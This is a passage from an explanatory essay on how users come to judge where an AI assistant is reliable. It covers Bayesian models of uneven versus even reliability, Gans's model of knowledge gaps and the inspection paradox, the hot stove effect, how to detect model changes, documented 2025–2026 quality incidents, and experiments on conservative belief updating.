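Most assistants probably fall between these extremes, and Kemp and colleagues' α describes where. Like the strength of a prior, α is the number of imagined results that the average counts for when the user turns to a new kind of task. In every row of the table, the estimate before the first attempt is 0.60.

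| α | Estimate after one success | Estimate after one failure | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (uneven assistant) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Very large (even assistant) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 8% |

The lawyer can tell the two assistants apart by repeating the same kind of task. If the assistant gets one notice period right and another wrong, it must be the even one, since the uneven assistant never gives mixed results on the same kind of task. With the even assistant, five attempts at one kind will include both a success and a failure 91% of the time. If all five succeed or all five fail, a lawyer who initially thought both assistants equally likely should be 92% confident of having the uneven one. Trying five different kinds once each would not help, because any pattern of results is as likely with one assistant as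 with the other. These conclusions assume that the assistant doesn't change during the test.

Repeating one kind of clause works so well because the lawyer knows that the even assistant's success rate is 60% on every kind. Without that knowledge, five successes might only mean that the assistant is good at this kind of clause, and the lawyer would do better to spread the repeats across several kinds. Kemp and colleagues simulated 64 draws from bags that each held marbles of one colour. Their model gave the strongest support for bags being uniform when the draws were two marbles from each of 32 bags. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags provided no evidence about uniformity.

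A user who only wants to know the average is better off avoiding repeats instead, because for a fixed number of attempts, the error in the average is smallest when each attempt is at a new task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) calculate that, if tasks differ much more than repeated runs do, trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying ten tasks 40 times each. But a user who never repeats a task can't tell from the results which of the two assistants was tested.

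When researchers have repeated tasks, the results have been closer to those of the uneven assistant. The next table uses data from *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* to compare the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts with the share expected at each extreme.

| Model | Success on one run | Three of three if every task had the same rate | Three of three observed | Three of three if each task always or never succeeded |
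|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% | 50.8% |

In the model of Kemp and colleagues, these figures correspond to an α of about 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.5. With GPT-5, one success on a task should raise a user's estimate of the chance of success on that task from 58% to about 86%. These were exact repeats, so the figures show how much a user learns about the same task, not about one that only looks similar.

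### What more testing can remove

The two assistants are equally unpredictable on a first attempt, but checking answers makes only the uneven one more predictable. The lawyer doesn't know at first which kinds of clause it can handle, and can find out by checking one answer of each kind. The lawyer may already know the even assistant's error rate exactly, but each of its answers will still have a 40% chance of being wrong.

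This affects whether testing is worthwhile. If the lawyer will hand over a kind of lookup only when the assistant gets at least 90% right, neither assistant qualifies for any kind before testing. After checking one answer on each of ten kinds, the lawyer can expect to hand over about six of them to the uneven assistant, but no amount of testing would justify handing any to the even one.

The variance of a single result can be split to match. If *p* is the average success rate and *q* is the rate for a particular kind of task, then

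*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *q* between kinds + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

Testing a kind of task removes the uncertainty in the first term but not the second. The total uncertainty is 0.24 for both assistants, but all of it is in the first term for the uneven assistant and in the second for the even one.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured how much of the total variance in results came from differences between questions, a share called the intraclass correlation. They ran two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of general assistants. The share was between 0.63 and 0.77 for GPT-5, depending on the difficulty level, and between 0.30 and 0.66 for GPT-4o. Most of the unpredictability in GPT-5's results therefore came from not knowing which questions it could answer.

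They treat a high share as a sign of a more consistent and predictable agent, which is true for tasks the user has already tried. But a high share doesn't make an untried task easier to predict, since the uneven assistant has the highest possible share and the even one has the lowest. A low share doesn't always mean results are hard to predict, either. GPT-4o had its lowest share on the hardest questions, where it got 6.6% right. Someone who expected it to fail every time would have been correct on 93% of attempts.

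Uncertainty that looks irreducible may also disappear when the user sorts tasks differently. For example, more testing never helps a user who groups the coffee shop and car wash errands together, but noticing that only the car wash requires the car does.

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn when an AI makes mistakes. Players saw objects on an assembly line and could either accept a simulated AI's judgement or override it. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. In one version, the AI was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took dozens of rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant. The player made most of the mistakes before about round 45. Players earned more when a simple rule described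 the errors, but to someone who sorted the objects by shape alone, the AI would have seemed to fail on circles at random.

Results sometimes vary because the user has left something unsaid. In the tests of computer-use agents, the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it solved three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. On the second measure, Kimi 2.5 improved less, from 35.7% to 38.2%. The researchers could consult the code that graded the tasks, so ordinary users might gain less from clarifying their own instructions. Still, some of the seemingly random variation came from requests that the agent could reasonably interpret in more than one way.

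Testing could remove the uncertainty but may take too many tests. The uneven assistant has to be tested on every kind of task, and a user who has learned that results on one task reveal little about similar ones will distinguish a great many kinds. Gans considers a user who always tests the task they are least sure about. If reliability varies smoothly, the remaining uncertainty about the least familiar task shrinks at least as fast as roughly (log *t*)ᵈ⁺¹ / *t*, where *t* is the number of tests and *d* is the number of ways in which tasks can differ. Gans calls this a speed limit, although strictly it is a minimum speed. The guarantee is much weaker when *d* is large, so it is more useful to a lawyer who asks the same few questions about standard leases than to one who uses the assistant for whatever comes up.

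## What it costs not to know where an assistant is reliable

Few users can test an assistant on every kind of task, so most have to decide whether to use it without knowing which tasks it handles well. Gans offers a theoretical model for calculating how much users lose by not knowing this. The model contains no data on users, and its numbers follow from assumptions about where an assistant's knowledge lies and where users' tasks fall.

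### Uneven spans

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered knowledge points on the line, the assistant has the right answer. For a task between two of these points it interpolates, which means drawing a straight line from the answer on one side to the answer on the other. The true answers follow Brownian motion, the standard model of a random path, so they wander more the wider the gap. If a task is a distance *s* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

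*s*(*X* − *s*) / *X*

This is zero at either end of the gap, *X*/4 in the middle, and *X*/6 on average. It measures how far off an answer is likely to be, so a low error means high reliability.

Gans compares the line to a bridge on which the knowledge points are pylons and the planks between them sag more when the span is long. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

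0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

This is the inspection paradox. A random point on the line is more likely to fall in a long span because long spans cover more of the line. A test that counted each span once would give an average error of 5/6, or 0.83, while a user whose tasks fall evenly along the line would face an average of 6.8/6, or 1.13.

In general, the user's average gap is the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. On the bridge, that factor is 1.36. It is 2 in the main version of the model, where the knowledge points fall at random with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a random task averages 2/λ, so the average error is 1/(3λ) instead of 1/(6λ).

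So users can encounter more failures than a test's average score suggests, but only if the test gives too little weight to the wide gaps. If a test drew its tasks evenly along the line, it would sample wide gaps as often as users encounter them, and its score would match their experience. Gans argues that many tests are closer to counting each gap once. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding, give roughly equal weight to each component task. But the argument depends on the components they cover worst also being the ones that take up most of real use, which equal weighting doesn't establish.

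### The value of seeing local reliability

A user who can't see how reliable the assistant is on a given task has to use it for everything or for nothing. To compare these options, Gans sets the value of a perfect answer at 1 and the value of doing without the assistant at 0. The value of any other answer is 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the error at which the assistant becomes no better than doing without. *q* is large if mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and small if they do a lot of harm.

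Since the average error is 1/(3λ), using the assistant for everything gains 1 − 1/(3λ*q*) per task on average. The user should therefore adopt it only if

*R* = 3λ*q* ≥ 1

Here *R* is the error a user can tolerate divided by the average error they will encounter. A user who relied on a score that counted each gap once would estimate the average error at half its true value and adopt the assistant whenever *R* was at least 0.5. At *R* = 0.5, they would expect to break even but would lose 1 per task, as much as a perfect answer gains.

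A user who can see the expected error on each task before deciding can hand over only the tasks where it is at most *q*. This user gains something at every *R*, because some tasks always lie close to a knowledge point. The table gives the average gain per task, calculated from Gans's formulas, with tasks the user keeps counted as zero.

| *R* | Gain without seeing local reliability | Gain when seeing it | Share of tasks handed over when seeing it |
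|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% |

The loss from not knowing where the assistant is reliable is the difference between the two gains. It is greatest at *R* = 1, when the assistant is almost good enough to use for everything. Knowing how reliable the assistant is on each task is then worth 0.34 per task, about a third of the value of a perfect answer. At *R* = 4, this information is worth almost nothing.

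The same thing happens on the bridge. If *q* is 1, which corresponds to tolerating an average span of 6 metres, a user who can't see the pylons should refuse to cross, because the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. They would lose 0.13 per task by crossing anyway. A user who can see the pylons can use all of each short span and about 1.2 metres at each end of each long one. These stretches cover 43% of the tasks, and using them gains 0.24 per task, averaged over all tasks.

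Real users usually know only partly where an assistant is reliable. Gans notes that a noisy signal of local reliability would put the user between the two columns, depending on how noisy the signal is.

### What more knowledge changes

Gans treats a better model as one with more knowledge points. Doubling their density on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The plain average falls from 5 to 2.5 and the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.4, so the average error halves. But 80% of the walker's distance is still on long spans, and the ratio of the two averages is still 1.36. The ratio also stays the same when the points are scattered at random, because extra density shrinks all gaps in proportion and leaves CV at 1.

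According to Gans, this helps explain why surprising failures persist while test scores improve. The model only partly supports this explanation. Relative unevenness stays the same, but a user's tolerance for error doesn't shrink with the gaps. When density doubles and *R* goes from 1 to 2, the share of tasks with an error above *q* falls from 38% to 12%, a bigger proportional drop than in the average error. Failures that matter to a given user should therefore become rarer quite quickly, unless the user moves to work where mistakes matter more. The remaining failures may be more surprising, though, because the user has come to expect success.

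The effect of an improvement also depends on where it happens. Adding a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and lowers the walker's average to 3.6. Putting it in the middle of the 2-metre span instead lowers the walker's average only to 6.6. The plain average is 3.3 metres in both cases, so a user who hears only that the score went up can't tell where the improvement happened.

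### Where the assumptions fail

The exact formulas hold only if tasks lie on a line. Real tasks differ in many ways, so a gap becomes a region of tasks around a knowledge point. A random task is still more likely to fall in a large region than a small one, but Gans accepts that the factor of 2 may not hold for real tasks.

That factor also depends on the points being scattered at random. If they were evenly spaced, it would be 1, and using the assistant for everything would be worthwhile from *R* = 0.5. If a few gaps were very large, the factor could be far above 2. In general the threshold is *R* ≥ (1 + CV²)/2, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the gaps, but nobody has measured CV for a real assistant, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two tasks.

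Real models' knowledge is denser where training text was plentiful, not scattered at random. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites several studies in which models recalled facts much less well if the facts were rare in their training data, and the gap persisted in larger models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), likewise describes persistent failures on rare knowledge despite better average performance. These findings undermine the assumption that scaling shrinks every gap in proportion, but support the idea that some wide gaps remain.

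It also matters for the inspection paradox, because many users bring mostly common tasks. A walker who spent 80% of the distance on the short spans would have an average of 3.2 metres underfoot, which is better than the plain average of 5. On this bridge, the paradox reverses once the walker spends more than half the distance on short spans. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, states that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are the ones the system handles worst. That is easier to defend than the claim that users in general are overexposed to an assistant's weaknesses.

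People use AI assistants for some tasks more than others. Anthropic (2026) found that use of its chat service, Claude.ai, became more varied between November 2025 and February 2026. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19% over that period, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. That is a large share for ten tasks, but most traffic came from other tasks. These figures don't show whether the assistant did better on the common tasks, so we can't use them to determine the direction of the paradox.

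The consequences of not knowing where an assistant is reliable probably differ between users. A lawyer who handles standard office leases may work almost entirely on topics that the training data covers well, while one who specialises in farm tenancies on a small island may have everyday tasks that hardly appear in it.

In the model, the assistant gives the same answer every time, and all its errors come from gaps in knowledge. The model can therefore represent an assistant that always recommends walking to the car wash, but not one that gets the question right in 6 of 20 attempts.

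### How fast a user can learn the map

A user who can't see local reliability may be able to learn it by testing the assistant. The bound quoted earlier, for a user who always tests the task they are least sure about, is a special case of

*m* ≤ 4σ²γ / (*t* − *t*₀)

*m* is the variance of the user's belief about the least familiar task, σ² is the noise in each test, and *t* is the number of tests. The first *t*₀ tests reduce *m* to the level of the noise. γ is the most the user could learn about the whole map from *t* tests, and it grows faster when reliability changes abruptly between tasks or when tasks can differ in many ways.

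For quite an abrupt map (a Matérn kernel with a smoothness of ½), halving the bound takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in one way, 16 times as many if they differ in three ways, and 1,024 times as many if they differ in nine.

The bound doesn't rule out faster learning, but Gans's assumption that users treat tasks beyond a certain distance as unrelated implies a minimum number of tests. If the range of tasks is ten times as wide as the stretch that one test covers, the user needs at least ten tests to learn something about every task. If tasks vary that widely in each of three ways, the minimum is 1,000.

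Both results concern how sure the user becomes, not whether the user is right. Someone who wrongly believes that two kinds of task are alike will apply results from one to the other and become confident in a mistaken view of where the assistant is reliable. The results also hold only if the user checks each answer against the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people matched their reliance to an adviser's quality only when the researchers told them the right answers.

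The closest thing to evidence from real users is a comparison of new and experienced ones. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model, the country and the use case. This fits the idea that users learn where an assistant works, but experienced users may also write better requests, and people who got poor results may have left before six months. Because the comparison controls for the type of task, it also leaves out much of the benefit that Gans describes, which comes from choosing the right tasks to hand over.

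### The trap of not trying again

A user who stops using an assistant also stops learning how reliable it is. Suppose the lawyer who starts from Beta(9, 1) uses the assistant only while the estimate of its reliability is at least 0.85. A failure on any of the first three leases takes the estimate below that. If the assistant gets 95% of leases right, 14% of such lawyers stop within the first three leases, and about 19% stop eventually. They see no more results, so their estimate stays too low. A lawyer who overrates the assistant keeps using it and can correct the mistake. If it gets only 70% of leases right, the lawyer sees more failures and is certain to stop eventually.

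Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it occurs even if people use an option less after bad results rather than dropping it. In one example, an option's results have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Learners try it twice, then ten more times if those two results average above zero, or once more if they don't. The mean of the learners' final averages is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

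Following Bayes' rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average, because they account for how few results they have. But if the prior and the results are normally distributed, and better early results lead to more trials, most of these learners still end up with estimates that are too low, while a minority end up with estimates well above the average. A survey could therefore find that most users underrate an assistant even if all of them reasoned correctly.

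Gans also considers what happens when the assistant improves. In this part of the model, the user is cautious and hands over a task only if the estimated error plus a margin for uncertainty is within *q*, so uncertainty alone can stop the user from delegating. Suppose the lawyer has given up on the assistant for break clauses, and the provider releases a version that handles them perfectly. If the lawyer learns only from the tasks handed over, and regards those tasks as unrelated to break clauses, the lawyer will still not use the assistant for break clauses. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* also assumes that users get feedback only on the tasks they delegate.

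The lawyer can learn of an improvement indirectly, by checking the assistant on a task that seems related. Suppose the lawyer's beliefs about errors on notice periods and break clauses each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and each check has a noise variance of 0.25. If the error on a notice period is 0.5 lower than expected, the lawyer should lower the expected error on break clauses by 0.8/1.25 × 0.5, or 0.32. As in the hierarchical models described earlier, a user who has found the assistant very uneven will infer less about one task from another, and so is more likely to stay in the trap.

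Gans assumes that a new version is never worse at any task. If updates can make the assistant worse at some tasks, some of the lawyer's caution may be justified. But the trap arises only if the lawyer has to rely on the assistant to test it. They can instead give it a lease they have already read and compare the answers to learn whether it has improved.

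## Telling a changed assistant from an erratic one

Suppose the lawyer's assistant has correctly found the notice periods in leases for weeks and then gets one wrong. The error may be chance, since an assistant that is right 90% of the time still fails on one lease in ten. The lease may be unusually hard, or the assistant may have changed, perhaps because the provider replaced the model.

If the failure was chance, the lawyer should lower the estimate slightly and carry on. If the lease was hard, the lawyer should expect less of the assistant on similar leases but not on others. If the assistant has changed, the lawyer should give little weight to the weeks of success, because they show how it performed before the change. Pulcu and Browning, in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the general principle that events should influence beliefs less when outcomes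 are noisy and more when the process behind them is changing.

### How suspicion raises the learning rate

One rule covers both responses:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, and α is the *learning rate*, the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. If the success rate is fixed, α is 1 / (*S* + 1), which shrinks as results accumulate. A user who thinks the assistant may have changed needs a higher rate. Two studies of learning in changing conditions, *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* and *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning*, use the formula

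α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Here Ω is the probability, given the latest result, that a change has just happened, and τ is the weight the result should get if nothing has changed. A user who is less sure of the old estimate has a larger τ.

Suppose the lawyer marks the assistant's lease summaries out of 100. They average 90, τ is 0.01, and the latest one gets 40. If the lawyer is certain that the assistant hasn't changed, the estimate should fall to 89.5. If the lawyer thinks there is a 20% chance that it has changed, α is 0.208 and the estimate should fall to about 80. If the lawyer puts that chance at 90%, the estimate should fall to 45.

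The formula suits marks because a single mark gives a good idea of the new level. A right or wrong answer reveals much less. If the lawyer were certain of a change, the formula would set α to 1, and one wrong answer would take the estimate to zero. For right and wrong answers it is better to apply Bayes' rule directly. Say the lawyer starts from Beta(90, 10) and thinks that a changed assistant could have any success rate. A changed assistant then has a 50% chance of failing on the next lease, and an unchanged one has a 10% chance. If *H* is the suspicion of a change before the failure, the suspicion afterwards is

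Ω = 0.5*H* / (0.5*H* + 0.1(1 − *H*))

The table shows the effect of one failure on an estimate of 0.90.

| Suspicion before the failure | Suspicion after it | Learning rate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.35 | 0.58 |

A lawyer who sees only a 5% chance that the assistant has changed gives the failure 14 times as much weight as one who has ruled out a change.

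These numbers depend on how reliable the lawyer expects a changed assistant to be. If the lawyer thinks a new version would probably also be right about 90% of the time, and gives it a Beta(9, 1) prior, a failure is equally likely with either version, so the suspicion stays at 5% and the estimate falls only to 0.89.

### How quickly a change shows

Several wrong answers in a row can settle whether an assistant has changed, but one seldom does. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 5% chance that the provider replaced the model this morning, and again has no idea how good a replacement would be. After one, two and three failures in a row, the lawyer's suspicion of a change should rise to 21%, 62% and 91%, and the estimate of the assistant's accuracy should fall to 0.77, 0.49 and 0.26. A lawyer who had ruled out a change would still estimate it at 0.87 after the third failure. If the second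 answer is right instead, the suspicion falls from 21% to 9%.

Changes are much harder to notice in an assistant that was already erratic. If the lawyer started from Beta(60, 40), an estimate of 0.60 with the same strength, one failure would raise the suspicion from 5% to 6%, and three in a row to only 16%.

The lawyer can learn more by retesting the assistant on a lease it has always got right. If it has found the notice period in that lease 20 times out of 20, a failure should raise the lawyer's suspicion from 5% to 37%, and a second failure on the same lease should raise it to 82%. An unusually hard lease can't explain these failures, because the old version handled this one reliably. Suitable tasks may be common, since Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of Li and colleagues' tasks in all 20 attempts.

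*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* derives one learning rule for lasting changes and another for one-off surprises, such as the dropped connection in the earlier example.

### How people respond to change

*Environmental dynamics shape human learning* (Foucault, Weber and Hunt, 2025, *eLife*) reports an experiment on whether people learn differently from abrupt changes and gradual drift. The experiment did not involve AI assistants. Sixty people played a game in which they moved a paddle around a ring to try to catch beams from a star, with 1,500 beams each. For 30 of them, the average direction of the beams stayed the same between sudden jumps, which came about once every 16 beams. For the other 30, it drifted a little with every beam. In both groups, the beams also switched between a narrow and a wide spread. Players could use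 a wide paddle, which caught more beams but earned fewer points for each.

Players who faced jumps moved the paddle by a much larger fraction of the error when the error was large, as they should if a large error probably means a jump. Those who faced drift moved it by a steadier fraction. All 30 players who faced jumps behaved more like a Bayesian model designed for jumps than like one designed for drift, as did three of the 30 who faced drift.

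Players could also tell a change of direction from an increase in spread, which is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether people can tell a changed assistant from an erratic one. They used the wide paddle more often for about two beams after a change of direction and for about ten after an increase in spread.

The researchers had told each group which kind of movement to expect, whereas users of an assistant have to work this out for themselves. In reviews published by *eLife*, reviewers of Foucault and colleagues' paper questioned how closely the players followed Bayes' rule. Players often left the paddle where it was after small errors. One reviewer noted that a person with a fixed learning rate who did this might also seem to learn faster from large errors. The researchers agreed to test that explanation and to fit their models to individual players.

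A beam's direction is more like a mark out of 100 than a right or wrong answer. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (Foucault and Meyniel, 2024) compared the two kinds of evidence. Its 96 participants tracked the position of a hidden snowball thrower in one task and the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel in the other, knowing that either could change without warning. Their learning rate jumped to nearly 1 at the first snowball after the thrower moved, but it rose more gradually after the wheel changed and was still higher than usual at the eighth colour. Both patterns closely matched the ideal. People can apparently respond sensibly to a change even when each result reveals little, at least if they know that changes happen and see every result.

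The most relevant evidence comes from research on automated advice. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be correct. In most conditions, the adviser's reliability changed without warning. In one, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the changes.

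The model that best described the students in seven of eight conditions keeps two running estimates, one with a low learning rate and one with a high one. It uses the slow estimate until the two differ by more than a threshold, and then uses the fast one. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, a Bayesian model with a single fixed success rate was the best description of at most 9% in any condition.

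Two rates are useful because a fixed rate can work well before a change and badly just after it, as *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* shows. Typical values in one of the ship experiments were 0.03 and 0.38. After a change, closing half the gap between the estimate and the adviser's new accuracy takes about 23 results at 0.03 and about two at 0.38. But at 0.38, the estimate for a stable adviser that is right 90% of the time would fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.04 at the lower rate.

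However, students also reacted strongly when nothing had changed. One group had an adviser that was right 75% of the time throughout. With that group's average learning rates and threshold, a person whose estimates were both 0.75 would drop to 0.42 after one error. By the calculation used for the lawyer, that would make sense only for someone nearly 80% sure that the adviser had just changed. Averages may not describe any individual, but they suggest that some people mistake ordinary errors for changes.

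### When an update improves accuracy but misleads users

A change can hurt users even if it makes the assistant better on average. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this in the assembly-line game described earlier. After 75 of 150 objects, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new version made only errors that the old one would also have made, while for others it also made errors on objects that the old version had judged correctly. Compared with players whose AI was never updated, the first group did better, but the second did worse because they had to relearn when to override the AI.

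The researchers measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right. They retrained simple prediction programs on 5,000 examples instead of 200. One program that predicted deaths in hospital improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on a standard measure of accuracy, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the update to each user.

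These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they used small classifiers and a simulated AI whose errors followed an exact rule. But the same problem can arise with any assistant whose user has learned where to trust it. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 leases right, including every office lease, so the lawyer checks only the other leases and catches all ten errors. The new version gets 94 right, but four of its six errors are on office leases, which the lawyer doesn't check. The assistant makes fewer errors, but the lawyer now misses four instead of none. After an update, the lawyer therefore needs to reconsider both the overall success rate and which leases to check.

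### Documented changes in 2025 and 2026

Providers have confirmed several cases of an assistant getting worse without an announced change of model. Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) describes one bug that affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and another that affected some Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic published those dates on 9 September, five weeks after the first bug appeared. Its later technical report, covered in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), said that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour.

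One user could hardly have detected this from their own results. If an assistant normally succeeds 90% of the time and every affected request fails, its success rate in the worst hour would be about 76%. A user who initially thought there was a 5% chance of that exact drop would need about 34 results, on average, to raise that estimate to 50%. If the bug affected only 1% of requests, the user would need more than 6,000. Complaints from other users could have justified more suspicion, although people are more likely to post about failures than successes.

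Such complaints can also point to a change that is hard to find. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had got worse. The Codex team's investigation, described in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. Users were also connecting more tools to it. Some users may therefore have blamed the assistant for a change in how they were using it, and could have checked by trying an old task in a short session with few tools.

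In January 2026 Fitch, a developer, traced a further fault that the investigation had missed. According to Fitch, it had been in Codex since 1 October, affected only certain set-ups, and produced no obvious error message. A provider's failure to find a cause is therefore only modest evidence that a user's assistant hasn't changed.

The most detailed case is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its coding assistant in spring 2026.

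| Dates | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default amount of reasoning | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | The assistant became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | Added an instruction to keep answers short | Scores fell by 3% on one test of coding quality |

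Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" because the changes affected different users at different times. The company found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

Some of the changes were easier for users to recognise than others. Anthropic announced the first in the product, so anyone who read the message had reason to discount old results and could restore the previous setting. The second would have looked like random failure to a user who kept a single estimate of capability for all sessions. But a user who compared resumed sessions with fresh ones could have found the pattern and avoided most of the failures by starting a new session after a break. The third was probably too small for one person to notice. None of the changes affected Anthropic's API, so developers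 who also used the models directly through it could have run the same task both ways to see whether the problem was in the model or in Claude Code.

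## How much users revise their estimates in practice

In the ship experiments, students' estimates of an automated adviser lagged behind changes in its reliability. Biswas and colleagues ran a simpler test, in which an AI assistant's reliability stayed the same throughout each task, and measured how much people revised their estimates of it after each success or failure. On average, people revised their estimates about half as much as the Beta–Bernoulli model required. A reanalysis of the data in August 2026 found that two thirds of the reported estimates hadn't changed at all, which makes the average harder to interpret.

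### One assistant, three tasks

The researchers recruited US adults online and excluded 53 who failed comprehension checks or broke the rules, leaving 240. Each person did three tasks with one simulated assistant: deciding whether sentences contained a grammatical error, planning one-day trips, and answering questions about pictures. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right on 30% of the sentences, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions, with errors at random positions. Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 rounds in all, and each task came first, second and third equally often.

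In every round, people either answered for themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. Before each task, they also gave a starting belief, their confidence in their own ability, and answers to two hypothetical questions about how they would react to the assistant's next result.

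The assistant's accuracy was fixed for each task, so differences between tasks could come from the accuracy or from the task itself. In the grammar task, the assistant answered yes-or-no questions correctly only 30% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, so a user who noticed this could do well by giving the opposite answer.

### How far each result moved an estimate

The researchers used the gap between a person's answers to the two hypothetical questions to calculate the strength of that person's prior, and from that how much a Bayesian would revise the estimate after each result. Suppose someone starts at 60% and says they would move to 64% if the assistant's next answer were right and to 54% if it were wrong. Their prior then has the same weight as nine observed results, so a first success should add 4 points and a second another 3.3.

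The researchers compared people's actual changes with these steps in a regression, where a slope of 1 would mean people moved as far as they should. The slope was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.06. People moved in the right direction but not far enough, which is called *conservative updating*. This estimate uses the 3,430 updates that remained after the strictest checks on the hypothetical answers. Looser checks, which kept up to 6,560 updates, gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

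A slope of a half shows that people moved half as far as their own hypothetical answers implied. This doesn't by itself show that they broke Bayes' rule, because the rule allows a prior of any strength, and their answers may have understated how settled their opinions were. If someone's answers implied a prior strength of 10 but the true strength was 21, their first step would be 50% of the expected size and their tenth about 65%. Ten rounds are too few to distinguish this person reliably from one who always moves half as far as they should.

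Random error in the hypothetical answers would also lower the slope. Suppose everyone has a prior that carries as much weight as nine results and updates perfectly. The true gap is 10 points, but half of them report 5 and half report 15. The slope for the first result would then be 0.8 instead of 1, because people who overstate the gap have the largest expected steps, which count most in the regression, and their actual steps are smaller than expected. Errors of some kind were probably common, since the strictest checks removed more than half of the updates.

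People may also react differently to imagined and real results. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) had participants guess which of two bags a coloured ball came from. Some saw the ball first, while others said what they would think if it were a particular colour. Those who only imagined a colour reacted less, and their answers were over 50% further from the Bayesian ones. Considering both colours side by side removed the difference, but only when the two were equally informative. If judgements of an assistant work the same way, people should revise their estimates more after a real result than they said they would. This bias therefore can't explain a slope below 1, and may have hidden some of the conservatism.

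The experiment also covers only the beginning of learning. Starting from 60% with a prior worth ten results, a perfect Bayesian would raise the estimate only to 75% after nine successes in ten picture questions, and would lower it to 45% after three successes in ten grammar questions. Someone who revised half as much would end at 67.5% and 52.5%. We can't tell from the data whether such a person would get close to the truth after a few hundred results. Strickland and colleagues report that estimates in the ship experiments had not fully converged after 120 to 160 decisions, but the adviser's reliability usually changed during that time. In both settings people saw the right answer every time, so users who have to check for themselves probably learn more slowly.

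### Reports that did not move

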